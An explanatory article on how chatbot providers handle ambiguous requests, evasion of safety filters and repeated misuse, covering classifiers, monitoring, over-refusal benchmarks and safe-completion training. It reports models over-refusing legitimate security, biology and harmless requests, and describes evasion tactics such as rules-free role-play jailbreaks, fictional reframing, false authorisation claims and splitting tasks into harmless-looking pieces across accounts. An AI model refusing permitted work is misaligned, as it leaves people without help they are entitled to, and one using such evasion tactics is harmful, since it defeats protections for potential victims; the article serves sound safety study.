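# Hard cases for chatbot safeguards: ambiguous requests, evasion of safety filters and repeated misuse

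## What chatbot safeguards do and which cases are hard for them

Chatbot safeguards are measures a company uses to keep its AI chatbot from helping people do harm. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all use them. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model. Filters check messages, monitoring systems look for patterns in past conversations, staff review suspicious cases, and companies penalize accounts.

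A safeguard should stop someone who wants help planning a bombing but not a student writing an essay about one, and the two can be hard to distinguish by what they type. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, attributes misuse to the fact that generative AI cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones. Safeguards therefore make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a legitimate request that a safeguard treats as harmful, as when a nurse asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller and is refused. A false negative is a harmful request that it treats as legitimate, as when a fraudster obtains a convincing fake bank notice because the request looked like office work.

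A wrongful refusal by the model itself is usually called over-refusal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, treats over-refusal as a real problem. The forms Anthropic wants Claude to avoid include refusing a reasonable request because of very unlikely harms and giving a watered-down answer without saying so.

Since no single measure avoids both mistakes, providers combine several. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds every current technique flawed but expects layering them to give much stronger protection. In the foreword to OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), the co-chairs of a US attorneys general's task force on AI also call for layered safeguards rather than any single technical control. But layers help only to the extent that they fail on different requests. If a model and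 a filter learned from the same examples, a phrasing that got past one would probably get past the other. For this reason, OpenAI trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, as it explains in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its most capable model of September 2026.

### The model's training

*Claude's Constitution* gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot which common household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. The user may be cleaning a bathroom or planning to hurt someone.

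Developers shape how a model responds to requests before users send any. People or other AI models rate sample answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse of Google's model, describes such training as the first line of defence but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says ChatGPT should refuse to give instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. It should still discuss violence for historical, educational or preventive reasons, but without operational detail.

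Anthropic thinks Claude can probably answer the household-chemicals question by explaining which products not to combine and why. Most people who ask are curious or careful, the information is easy to find, and a safety warning gives little help to the rare person who means harm. Claude should be more hesitant about a request for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home, because that is more plainly a request for something harmful.

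The model works from the conversation and any instructions from the business that runs the app. It typically cannot check who is asking or why. A user's claim to be a doctor may be true, and Anthropic lets Claude give it some weight, but warns that people also make such claims falsely to get past a refusal. The model usually does not have access to the user's other conversations either, although OpenAI has built a safeguard that combines warning signs from several of them.

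Training can also fail when users deliberately try to get around it. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a request that its safeguards should stop, such as by asking the chatbot to play a character who has no rules. Anthropic tells Claude that it is not the only safeguard and need not act as the last line of defence. This lets Claude answer more generously in grey areas, but doing so is prudent only if the other safeguards catch some of the misuse that Claude misses.

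### Classifiers on input and output

A classifier is a model that scores how likely a message or a whole exchange is to be harmful. If it can also block messages, people call it a filter. Anthropic builds its classifiers from versions of Claude and can run several at once, each to detect a specific type of harm, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

A provider can place a classifier before the model, after it, or both. In OpenAI's image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, text classifiers check a request before the system draws anything, and a final check examines the finished picture before the user gets it. An input check can stop a request early but cannot take account of the answer. The reply to the household-chemicals question could be a safety warning or a recipe, and only an output check can distinguish between them.

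The provider picks a threshold, and the classifier blocks, escalates or reports messages that score above it. In its 2026 account of the cybersecurity filters on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that it blocks out of caution even though many of them are harmless. Widening the margin reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

The number of honest people a given threshold affects depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful before filtering. If one message in 10,000 is harmful (a base rate of 0.01%), even a filter that seldom flags honest messages can raise more false alarms than true ones, because there are so many more honest messages. *Claude's Constitution* applies a similar intuition to individual questions. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the household-chemicals message.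 All of them get much the same treatment, so the reply works like a policy for the whole group. For a dangerous enough task, Anthropic would have Claude decline even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others.

Anthropic can respond to a high score in ways other than a refusal. It can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, for example when a user seems to be producing spam, or pass the request to a less capable model, which is called a fallback.

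Checking everything closely would be slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses two stages for the most dangerous subjects. A fast classifier detects whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the response against a list of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. When the activations resemble patterns that precede harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until another check has finished.

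Whether a request is legitimate often depends on facts that these safeguards do not establish. Security professionals, for example, break into systems with the owners' permission, using the same methods as criminals. Anthropic says the difference is who does the work and under what authorization, and a classifier that reads only the request can confirm neither. Outsiders also know little about exactly what the safeguards block. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on deployed models, reports that Google keeps its classifiers' weights and thresholds proprietary and that Anthropic has not published a full list of its reasons for refusal.

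### Monitoring, human review and account action

After the chatbot has replied, the provider can examine many messages together. A question about household chemicals is more worrying if the same person spent the previous evening writing threats against a neighbour. OpenAI says that a message can seem harmless alone while a pattern within or across conversations suggests something more concerning. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. This can expose, for example, an automated propaganda campaign in which each post would pass as ordinary writing. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, scores customers' usage by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional.

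This kind of monitoring may detect misuse only after the user has the answer, and it covers only what the provider can collect. Many people reach a model through another company's app, and the provider may then have a record of only one business account for thousands of users. These businesses can choose to send Anthropic an identifier for each end user, which helps it pinpoint violations. Microsoft lets some customers with highly confidential data opt out of human review, but warns that its abuse detection may then be less accurate.

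Human reviewers can supply judgment that software lacks. At OpenAI, trained staff read a flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's relevant behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, find a violation or send the case on for closer study. Microsoft first uses an automated reviewer, often another language model, and brings in employees when that reviewer is unavailable or its confidence is too low. Reviewers depend on the software to send them cases, however, so they never see violations that no system flags. Privacy rules also limit what they may open. A reviewer who sees only the household-chemicals question has no more information about the sender's purpose than the classifier had.

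Finally, the provider can act against the account, with steps ranging from closer monitoring to a ban and, in the most serious cases, a report to the police. It can use the account's history to decide, but it may not know whether one person has two accounts or two people share one. OpenAI calls enforcement at this level "a coarse tool" for dual-use subjects, where the same knowledge serves both protection and attack. A ban also prevents the person from using the chatbot for harmless purposes.

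### The three hard cases

OpenAI published *Our commitment to community safety* on 28 April 2026 to explain how it handles violence and threats in ChatGPT. OpenAI says it is especially focused on three kinds of hard cases: inputs that may be legitimate or may pose a risk, sophisticated attempts to evade safeguards, and people who repeatedly try to misuse the service. OpenAI covers these cases in one sentence and gives no examples, but everyday examples are easy to find.

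The household-chemicals question is an ambiguous request, as is a question about how predators win children's trust, which a worried parent and a predator could type in identical words. A better classifier would not resolve the ambiguity, because the message does not show the sender's intent.

Evasion is different because the user has a definite purpose and disguises it. For example, a man asks for a threatening letter to his former partner, gets a refusal, and then asks for the same letter as part of a short story. Reading the whole conversation more carefully can help, at least in principle, because it still contains the earlier request and perhaps the partner's real name and street.

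Repeated misuse can be hard to stop even when the requests are neither ambiguous nor disguised. For example, someone who sells fake concert tickets loses an account after asking for scam messages, then signs up again with another e-mail address and carries on. The provider might easily recognise and refuse each new request, but to enforce the ban it must also link the new account to the old one, which is harder.

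### How the cases feed one another

In practice the three cases occur together, and evaders use ambiguity to hide harmful requests. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic notes that scientists who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and that sophisticated actors exploit such overlaps to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The best way to disguise a harmful request is therefore to copy one that the provider wants to answer. If the provider makes an exception for vaccine researchers, evaders know to pose as vaccine researchers.

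Evasion usually takes many attempts. GAO describes automated attacks in which AI systems reword a harmful request, judge the result and try again until a version gets through. Even a successful jailbreak may not give an attacker enough help. In biology, OpenAI expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over multiple steps, so it worries less about one bad answer than about persistent probing. It also expects some users to split a harmful goal into steps that each look permissible, a tactic called decomposition, and to spread those steps over several sessions or accounts. Microsoft treats recurring jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent and raises a customer's abuse score in response.

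Honest users also retry after a refusal. The nurse whose dosage question the chatbot refused will probably reword it and mention her job. The provider's records will then show a blocked request, a new phrasing and an unverifiable claim about her profession, and an evader's record could look the same. Every false positive can therefore add misleading evidence to later monitoring. If the provider lowers its blocking threshold to catch more evaders, it will also block more nurses, and their retries will make retrying weaker evidence of evasion.

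In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including the defence of computer systems. The model also refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. A security researcher placed in that group by mistake would meet more refusals and have more reason to keep rephrasing requests, which could reinforce the mistake.

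## Requests whose purpose cannot be read from the text

When a provider wrongly treats a security researcher as a risk, it is usually because an attacker might have typed the same request. Doubts about a user's purpose come from several sources, and some are much easier to settle than others.

Some requests are ambiguous because they involve dual-use knowledge. A developer may ask a chatbot to search her company's program for security flaws before its release, and a thief who had copied the program would make the same request. Requests about fiction, history and news can be ambiguous because the user may want either an account of violence or help committing it. A student may ask why the plot to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand succeeded, and a novelist may want a kidnapper's phone call to sound real. The user's purpose is more doubtful when they ask for more practical detail than an essay or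 a novel could use.

Users' claims about their professions are another source of doubt. A man who asks how to open a padlock without its key may say that he is a locksmith, which would explain the request, but a burglar could make the same claim.

The wording of a request can be misleading. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process only wants to stop a program that has frozen. Conversely, a user might ask in friendly terms for help working out from a woman's public photos which café she visits and when, so that he can surprise her. His request contains no violent language, but a stalker would want the same information.

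Careful reading could resolve most cases of misleading wording, but it helps much less with the requests from the developer and the locksmith, because the missing fact is who is asking.

### Alarming words and harmful results

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, study the cases where wording misleads. They give each request two labels. Its semantic risk, *s*, is 1 if the wording sounds dangerous and 0 if it does not. Its outcome risk, *o*, is 1 if an answer would have a dangerous effect in the real world and 0 if it would not. The two labels produce four cells:

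| | Harmless outcome (*o* = 0) | Harmful outcome (*o* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild wording (*s* = 0)** | How to restart a frozen program. The model should answer. | A friendly request for a stranger's daily routine. Answering is harmful compliance. |
| **Alarming wording (*s* = 1)** | How to kill a Python process. Refusing is over-refusal. | An openly violent request for help with an attack. The model should refuse. |

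A model that judged requests only by their wording would do well when the wording matches the outcome. But it would wrongly refuse the Python question and wrongly provide the stranger's routine. Wu and colleagues call the second error a jailbreak, although a user can cause it without trying to evade safeguards.

Researchers wrote 150 groups of four requests to measure how often models refuse harmless requests that sound alarming and comply with harmful ones that sound mild. Each group covers the four combinations of alarming or mild wording and harmful or harmless outcome. In every request, a background sentence sets how alarming it sounds, and a question sets what an answer would lead to. The researchers tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 65% of the harmless requests in alarming words and complied with 18% of the harmful ones in mild words.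 A small DeepSeek reasoning model refused 5% and complied with 78%. The two models have almost the same combined score, 0.32 and 0.31, because the score averages the two errors. A provider therefore could not tell from the combined score alone which error its model makes more often.

Extra reasoning did not reliably help. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B over-refused 57% of the time, compared with 38% for the ordinary version, and complied with harmful requests about as often. Four other reasoning models over-refused less than 10% of the time but complied with 65% to 84% of the harmful requests.

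Training can sometimes reduce both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. Wu and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on 4,000 examples of reasoning about the consequences of an answer. On a separate test of harmful requests, Qwen then fulfilled 19%, down from 41%. On another test, of harmless requests, it answered 71%, up from 66%. Mistral fulfilled 16% of the harmful requests, down from 76%, but also answered slightly fewer of the harmless ones (68%, down from 71%). When the researchers trained Mistral on safe answers without the reasoning, it fulfilled just 7% of the harmful requests but answered only 42% of the harmless ones.

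These models are small and were already behind the leading chatbots in 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of how ChatGPT would respond today. The table also assumes that someone can determine the value of *o*. In the request to search for security flaws, *o* is 0 when the developer asks and 1 when the thief does, even though the text is identical.

### Over-refusal tests since 2023

*XSTest* (2023), the first test built to detect over-refusal, dealt mainly with alarming words. It contains 250 safe prompts that a model should answer and 200 unsafe ones that it should refuse. In *Tackling Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models*, its lead author, Röttger, gives the example of someone who asks where to buy a can of coke, which a model may treat as a question about cocaine. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and partly refused another 21.6%. Without its system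 prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, it still refused 14%. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered nearly all the safe prompts. *XSTest* attributes the refusals to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to certain words.

The newest models have largely stopped refusing harmless requests in their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, reports results for harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. The model refused none of them without a system prompt and 0.34% with the claude.ai app's system prompt. But the app's prompt also raised the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add needless or judgmental caveats.

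However, Anthropic ran these tests without its production classifiers, and users also experience a classifier block as a refusal. Specialists may also be refused more often than the general public. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts in matched sets of three. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a target, which is a common human drug target in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. Each model received each prompt five times, and overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

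The project's leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, breaks the refusals down by level of risk:

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 91% | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% | 91% |
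| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 97% | 95% | 95% |

GPT-5.5 refused less often overall than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but refused almost twice as many benign requests. A low refusal rate can also mean that a model answers requests it should refuse. Mistral Large 3 refused no benign prompts and almost no dual-use ones, and three models did not reliably refuse even a separate set of clearly dangerous prompts. The leaderboard scores models higher when they refuse more dual-use prompts, which is debatable, since a protein that binds a toxin could be the start of an antidote.

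Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) carried the same policy code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came from the route through which users access the model rather than from the model's reasoning about each request. If so, a Claude model could score near zero on Anthropic's test and still be unusable for some biologists.

Later models may have improved even in biology. *BenchBench-Protocol*, published in August 2026, gave nine models 1,490 requests about laboratory procedures. Eight, including Claude Opus 5 and the successor to Kimi K2.6, refused none, and the ninth, Gemini 3.6 Flash, refused 7.1%. The prompts differ from those in *RefusalBench*, so the difference between their results does not measure progress.

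Models also still react oddly to wording. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (November 2026) asked models to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that the researchers left it out of their analysis. On one task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure outcome came first. Two slightly older models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, refused none of these questions.

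### What a stated purpose is worth

A chatbot that is unsure of a request's purpose can ask the user. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation than previous models, for instance by asking what a requested item is for before starting work. The answer helps only if honest and dishonest users tend to answer differently.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people who send a certain request mean harm, and that 60% of both groups say they need it for work. Then 594 honest users and 6 harmful ones give this reason, so the share who mean harm among them is still 1%. An admission of bad intent is much stronger evidence, because honest users have little reason to make one.

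Leading models have given stated purpose more influence than this reasoning supports. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), Linder, Segal and colleagues, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, gave three frontier models two versions of one request. Both asked the model to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to hold passwords, copy them and delete the activity logs. Only the introduction, which gave the user's intent, differed, but all three models refused one version and complied with the other.

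Refusing someone who announces a theft is sensible, but complying when the purpose is left out is harder to defend, because cybersecurity experts judged that the task itself carries out core steps of stealing credentials and has limited defensive use. This single pair of requests shows that an attacker could sometimes succeed by not stating their purpose, though it cannot show how often models behave this way.

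Honest users may gain nothing from explaining why they are asking. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a false positive. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

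The models were most likely to refuse to help with some of the defenders' most important work. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off a system's weak points, and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none about reading activity logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. These were not matched pairs that differed only in wording, so riskier tasks may explain part of the gap.

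Campbell and colleagues found that a request's overall meaning predicted refusals better than its attack terms and claims of authorisation did. A program trained on those terms and claims scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while one trained on a numerical representation of each request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have refused requests that broadly resembled harmful ones, and a defender's questions naturally resemble an attacker's.

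Students who said they were on the defending team, or that the exercise was authorised, were refused more often than those who did not (21.8% against 11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that such a claim may mark the request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate it with jailbreaks because attackers often make similar claims falsely. When the researchers reworded refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Part of that fall could be chance, because a model may answer a request on the second try after refusing it on the first.

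The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, is for requests with both attack terms and a claim of authorisation. This is weak evidence, since the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests. The refusal counts are also somewhat too high. In a sample of 200 responses, the researchers' software labelled 50% as refusals, while human annotators labelled only 35% as refusals.

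Newer models may instead be too willing to believe a user's explanation. Anthropic finds that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Its reviewers also found the model slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when a user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. A developer can therefore make a model more trusting without making it better at telling honest explanations from dishonest ones.

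### Judging the content instead

Irregular proposes instead to ignore the stated purpose and judge what the answer would do. Its earlier article *Navigating Dual-Use* points out that a user can hide a harmful purpose by claiming to be testing his own system. The technical content is harder to disguise because the attacker needs it.

Linder and colleagues rate each request on five factors:

- **Offensive action contribution:** how much of an attack the model would carry out if it complied fully.
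- **Offensive risk:** how much harm the attack could do, assuming that the user means harm.
- **Technical complexity:** how much expertise the answer would supply.
- **Defensive benefit:** how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users:** how often honest users need such help.

Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the answer raises the chance of a successful attack, and offensive risk indicates how much damage the attack would do. Benefit and frequency indicate the answer's value to defenders. Linder and colleagues assess harm one answer at a time, because a few capable attackers cause much of the total damage, but they count benefits across all users. A low expected frequency is also a weak warning sign, because requests that support attacks are often unusual.

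The framework can distinguish between requests that a ban on a whole topic would treat the same. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for a way to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Three standard ways of classifying attacks put both in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request low-risk and quite common, because administrators often need to do this. They rated the Cisco request riskier and less common, partly because such devices are worse at detecting intruders.

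The ratings alone do not determine whether a chatbot should answer a request, so a provider still has to choose a policy. The strictest example in the paper allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Under that policy, a chatbot would refuse to review the settings that help protect a company's internet domain from forgery. This request contributes almost nothing to an attack and has significant defensive benefit, but the experts rated its risk as medium. Two looser policies would allow it.

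Anthropic applies a simpler content rule that lets Claude Fable 5.1 look for security flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but blocks the same work on compiled programs, the form that computers run. The company reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. The form of the file is therefore a rough clue to who is asking. The rule will sometimes be wrong, and Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program.

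The ratings are open to dispute. Irregular's summary of the framework, *Same Request, Different Outcome*, calls it a synthesis of expert judgment rather than objective measurement. Experts disagreed about how much skill one common task required, and their estimates of how often honest users make a request depended on where they had worked. Linder and colleagues have not built the software a chatbot would need to produce the ratings.

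A more basic problem is that the framework rates one request at a time, so it can miss decomposition, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless. The attackers did this in GTG-1002, a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. And when an attacker and a defender need the same thing, the provider cannot tell them apart by content alone. The framework can then only help the provider decide whether to answer both or refuse both.

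### One answer for everyone who might ask

A provider can also choose one reply for everyone who might plausibly send a message. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution takes this approach to the question about household chemicals, with 1,000 hypothetical senders as its example.

Most of the 1,000 people who ask the padlock question have probably lost a key, and a burglar could cut the lock anyway, so an answer does little harm. Most of those who ask about the woman's café may also be harmless, but they lose little from a refusal because they could ask her, while an answer gives a stalker just what he needs. The share of harmful senders is therefore not enough to decide whether to answer. Answering can be right even when many senders have bad motives, if the answer barely helps them.

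With this approach, a chatbot can take a stated purpose into account without having to believe it. The 1,000 people who say they are locksmiths probably include more locksmiths than the 1,000 who ask without explanation. The claim matters only as far as it changes the likely mix of people asking, which fits Anthropic's instruction to give such claims some weight.

One objection to judging an ambiguous request by who is likely to send it is that nobody has counted the senders, so the model has to guess. If it overestimates how many are criminals, it will over-refuse as badly as before. The mix of senders can also change, because once attackers learn that a phrasing gets an answer, more of them will use it. A guess that was once accurate will then be too generous.

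Giving everyone who sends the same request the same answer also ignores anything the provider knows about individual users. OpenAI's Model Spec, its counterpart to Anthropic's constitution, has separate principles for teenagers. OpenAI applies these as stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and dangerous challenges for users it knows or predicts to be under 18. The same request can therefore get different answers for an adult and a teenager. This suits the risk better, but an adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager will get refusals that the text of the request does not explain.

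Earlier messages can also narrow the group of people who might have sent a request. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations about violence and self-harm. Many people might send any one of the messages in these conversations, but far fewer would send all of them in that order.

### One security request under the three approaches

The developer's request from the start of this section shows where the approaches part. Linder and colleagues use a similar one, a search of a private program for common security flaws, and make it more dangerous in two steps:

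| Request | Judge by stated purpose | Judge by content | One policy for all likely senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the program for flaws | Answer if the user gives a good reason | Minimal contribution to an attack: probably answer | Answer |
| Also write working attack code for each flaw | Answer if the user claims to be a tester | Meaningful contribution: depends on the policy | Unclear |
| Also find vulnerable systems online and attack them | Refuse, unless the model believes a claim of permission | Nearly the whole attack: refuse | Refuse |

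If the model judges by stated purpose, the developer can get her search by saying that her company owns the program, but the thief can say the same. If the model treats such claims with suspicion, as the 2024 models seemed to, the developer might do better to say nothing about who owns it.

Under the content-based framework, the search contributes little to an attack, and the experts rated a similar request as quite common among defenders. If they also rated the search as low in risk and at least moderate in benefit, even the strictest policy would allow it. Attack code is harder to classify. If the experts rated it as medium in risk, moderate in benefit, uncommon among honest users and requiring several years' experience, only the most permissive of the three example policies would allow it.

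For the third approach, suppose that 990 of the 1,000 people who ask for the search work on the program and 10 have stolen it. Refusing them all would leave the 990 with less secure software, and the thieves could use an ordinary scanning tool instead. But few of the 990 need working attack code, because they can usually fix a flaw without it. If 100 of them ask for it along with all 10 thieves, the share who mean harm rises from 1% to 9%, and the code would help each thief more than the search would. Whether 9% is too many depends on how much harm is done by refusing a legitimate request and by helping a thief.

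Some of those 100 are professional testers who need the attack code to prove that a flaw is serious. Refusing everyone would block their work, but giving everyone the code would help the thieves. The provider may do better to explain only how to fix the flaw, or to check who the testers are.

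## Partial answers and verified users as responses to doubt

If a model can only comply or refuse, its response depends entirely on a guess about the user's purpose. If it mistakes a professional tester for a thief, the tester doesn't get even a general explanation that would be safe to give anyone.

Small changes in phrasing can change a model's guess about a user's intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two versions of a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance. The model answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise and flatly refused a slightly blunter version. Both versions asked for the same information, so one of the replies must have been wrong.

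### How safe-completion training works

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI use the term "safe completion" for an answer that helps as far as it safely can. OpenAI trained GPT-5 in two stages to give such answers.

In the first stage, a reasoning model receives a request along with OpenAI's written policy on the subject and an instruction to consult the policy before replying. It then gives a full answer if the request is harmless, a general answer without operational detail if the content is restricted, or a refusal with a brief reason and suggested alternatives. Another model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the request and trains the new model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

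In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and two scoring models read each one along with the request. One gives a safety score, *s*, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor or borderline violations. The other gives a helpfulness score, *h*, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering something useful instead. The reward for answer *i* is the product of the two scores:

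*r*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

Some invented scores for the tester's request show the effect:

| Answer | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working attack code | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation with a few risky details | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General explanation of the flaw and how to fix it | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

OpenAI multiplies the scores, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, and a safe but useless reply scores very low. If the scores were added instead, the attack code would total 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would barely favor the refusal.

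OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse any request that sought, or too closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". This allows partial answers to dual-use requests. The model may describe in broad terms the methods that car thieves commonly use, but it may not give a procedure or help a thief whose attempt has gone wrong. If a user clearly says that they want to hurt someone, the model should still refuse to give even general information that it would give to others.

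Irregular's framework also judges content, but it sorts requests into those to answer and those to refuse. A model trained on safe completions can instead adjust its answer.

### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons, both using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. In the controlled comparison, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in the kind of safety training. In the other, they compared o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

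GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. But the two models differ in many ways besides safe-completion training, so the controlled pair is better evidence for the method. In that pair, the training also made answers to dual-use prompts safer. It made little difference to safety on malicious prompts overall, though answers to those about illicit wrongdoing became slightly less safe. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably of the less serious kind.

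Their severity measurements give this some support. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A model that routinely leaves out details seems to reveal less when it misjudges a request.

The gains in helpfulness are harder to interpret. Among answers graded safe, the controlled safe-completion model scored over one point higher on malicious prompts, on a scale of 1 to 4. Some of that gain follows from the scoring rules, which give a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2.

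Human reviewers provide a check on this. OpenAI recruited people to compare pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without telling them which model wrote which answer or showing them its policy:

| Model | Answers rated safe | Rated the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
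| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers found the safe completions much more helpful and at least as safe. This is good evidence that the method works better than plain refusal on single answers, though all of the evidence comes from the company that built it.

The paper covers GPT-5 and does not show whether OpenAI trains its 2026 models the same way. OpenAI's April 2026 rules on violence call for the same kind of answer, since they let ChatGPT discuss attacks without giving operational detail, but a company could produce such answers by other means.

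### Which refusals users prefer

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 participants in the United States to play the role of a chatbot user and rate the replies. Each participant rated eight replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings of query and response. In one case, the user asks for some classic jokes, and the participant learns either that he is compiling a light-hearted book or that he wants jokes to use against particular groups.

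The chatbot replied in one of five ways:

- **Direct refusal:** it declines and says nothing more.
- **Explanation:** it declines and gives a reason.
- **Redirection:** it declines but offers related, safer information.
- **Partial compliance:** it gives general information without actionable detail and does not say that it is holding anything back.
- **Full compliance:** it gives a complete and specific answer.

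Participants liked full compliance best. Of the other four responses, partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction the least, by less than half as much as a direct refusal. Explanations and redirections fell in between. Ratings depended most on how well the reply matched the participant's expectations, and the motive participants had been given made almost no difference by itself.

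These ratings do not show that partial answers are safe. Participants also preferred full compliance when playing someone with a malicious motive, as one would expect, since it gave them what they wanted. Zheng and colleagues screened every reply beforehand to remove harmful content, so the study contained no dangerous answers to rate. The participants were also acting, and nobody could confirm that those given a malicious role kept to it.

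The partial compliance in this study is also less candid than OpenAI's version. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 openly declined to give the technical values before offering general guidance. Zheng and colleagues' chatbot was deliberately vague and gave "an illusion of compliance", the kind of answer Claude should avoid under Anthropic's constitution. A nurse who received a vague reply about a maximum dose might think it was the whole answer. Users may like partial answers less when the chatbot tells them what is missing, but the study did not test this.

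Zheng and colleagues also found that chatbots seldom gave partial answers on their own. They tested nine chatbots, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and six reward models, which score answers during training. The reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest of all the refusal styles. OpenAI's reward formula corrects for this by giving the model credit for whatever help it can safely give.

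### What a partial answer can still give away

OpenAI's formula scores each answer separately. Attackers can exploit this through decomposition, which splits a request into smaller ones. Three general answers could each get a safety score of 1, even if together they contain what would have scored 0 in a single reply. Yuan and colleagues themselves describe attackers who start with a respectable reason and nudge the model from high-level discussion towards quantities, tools and code.

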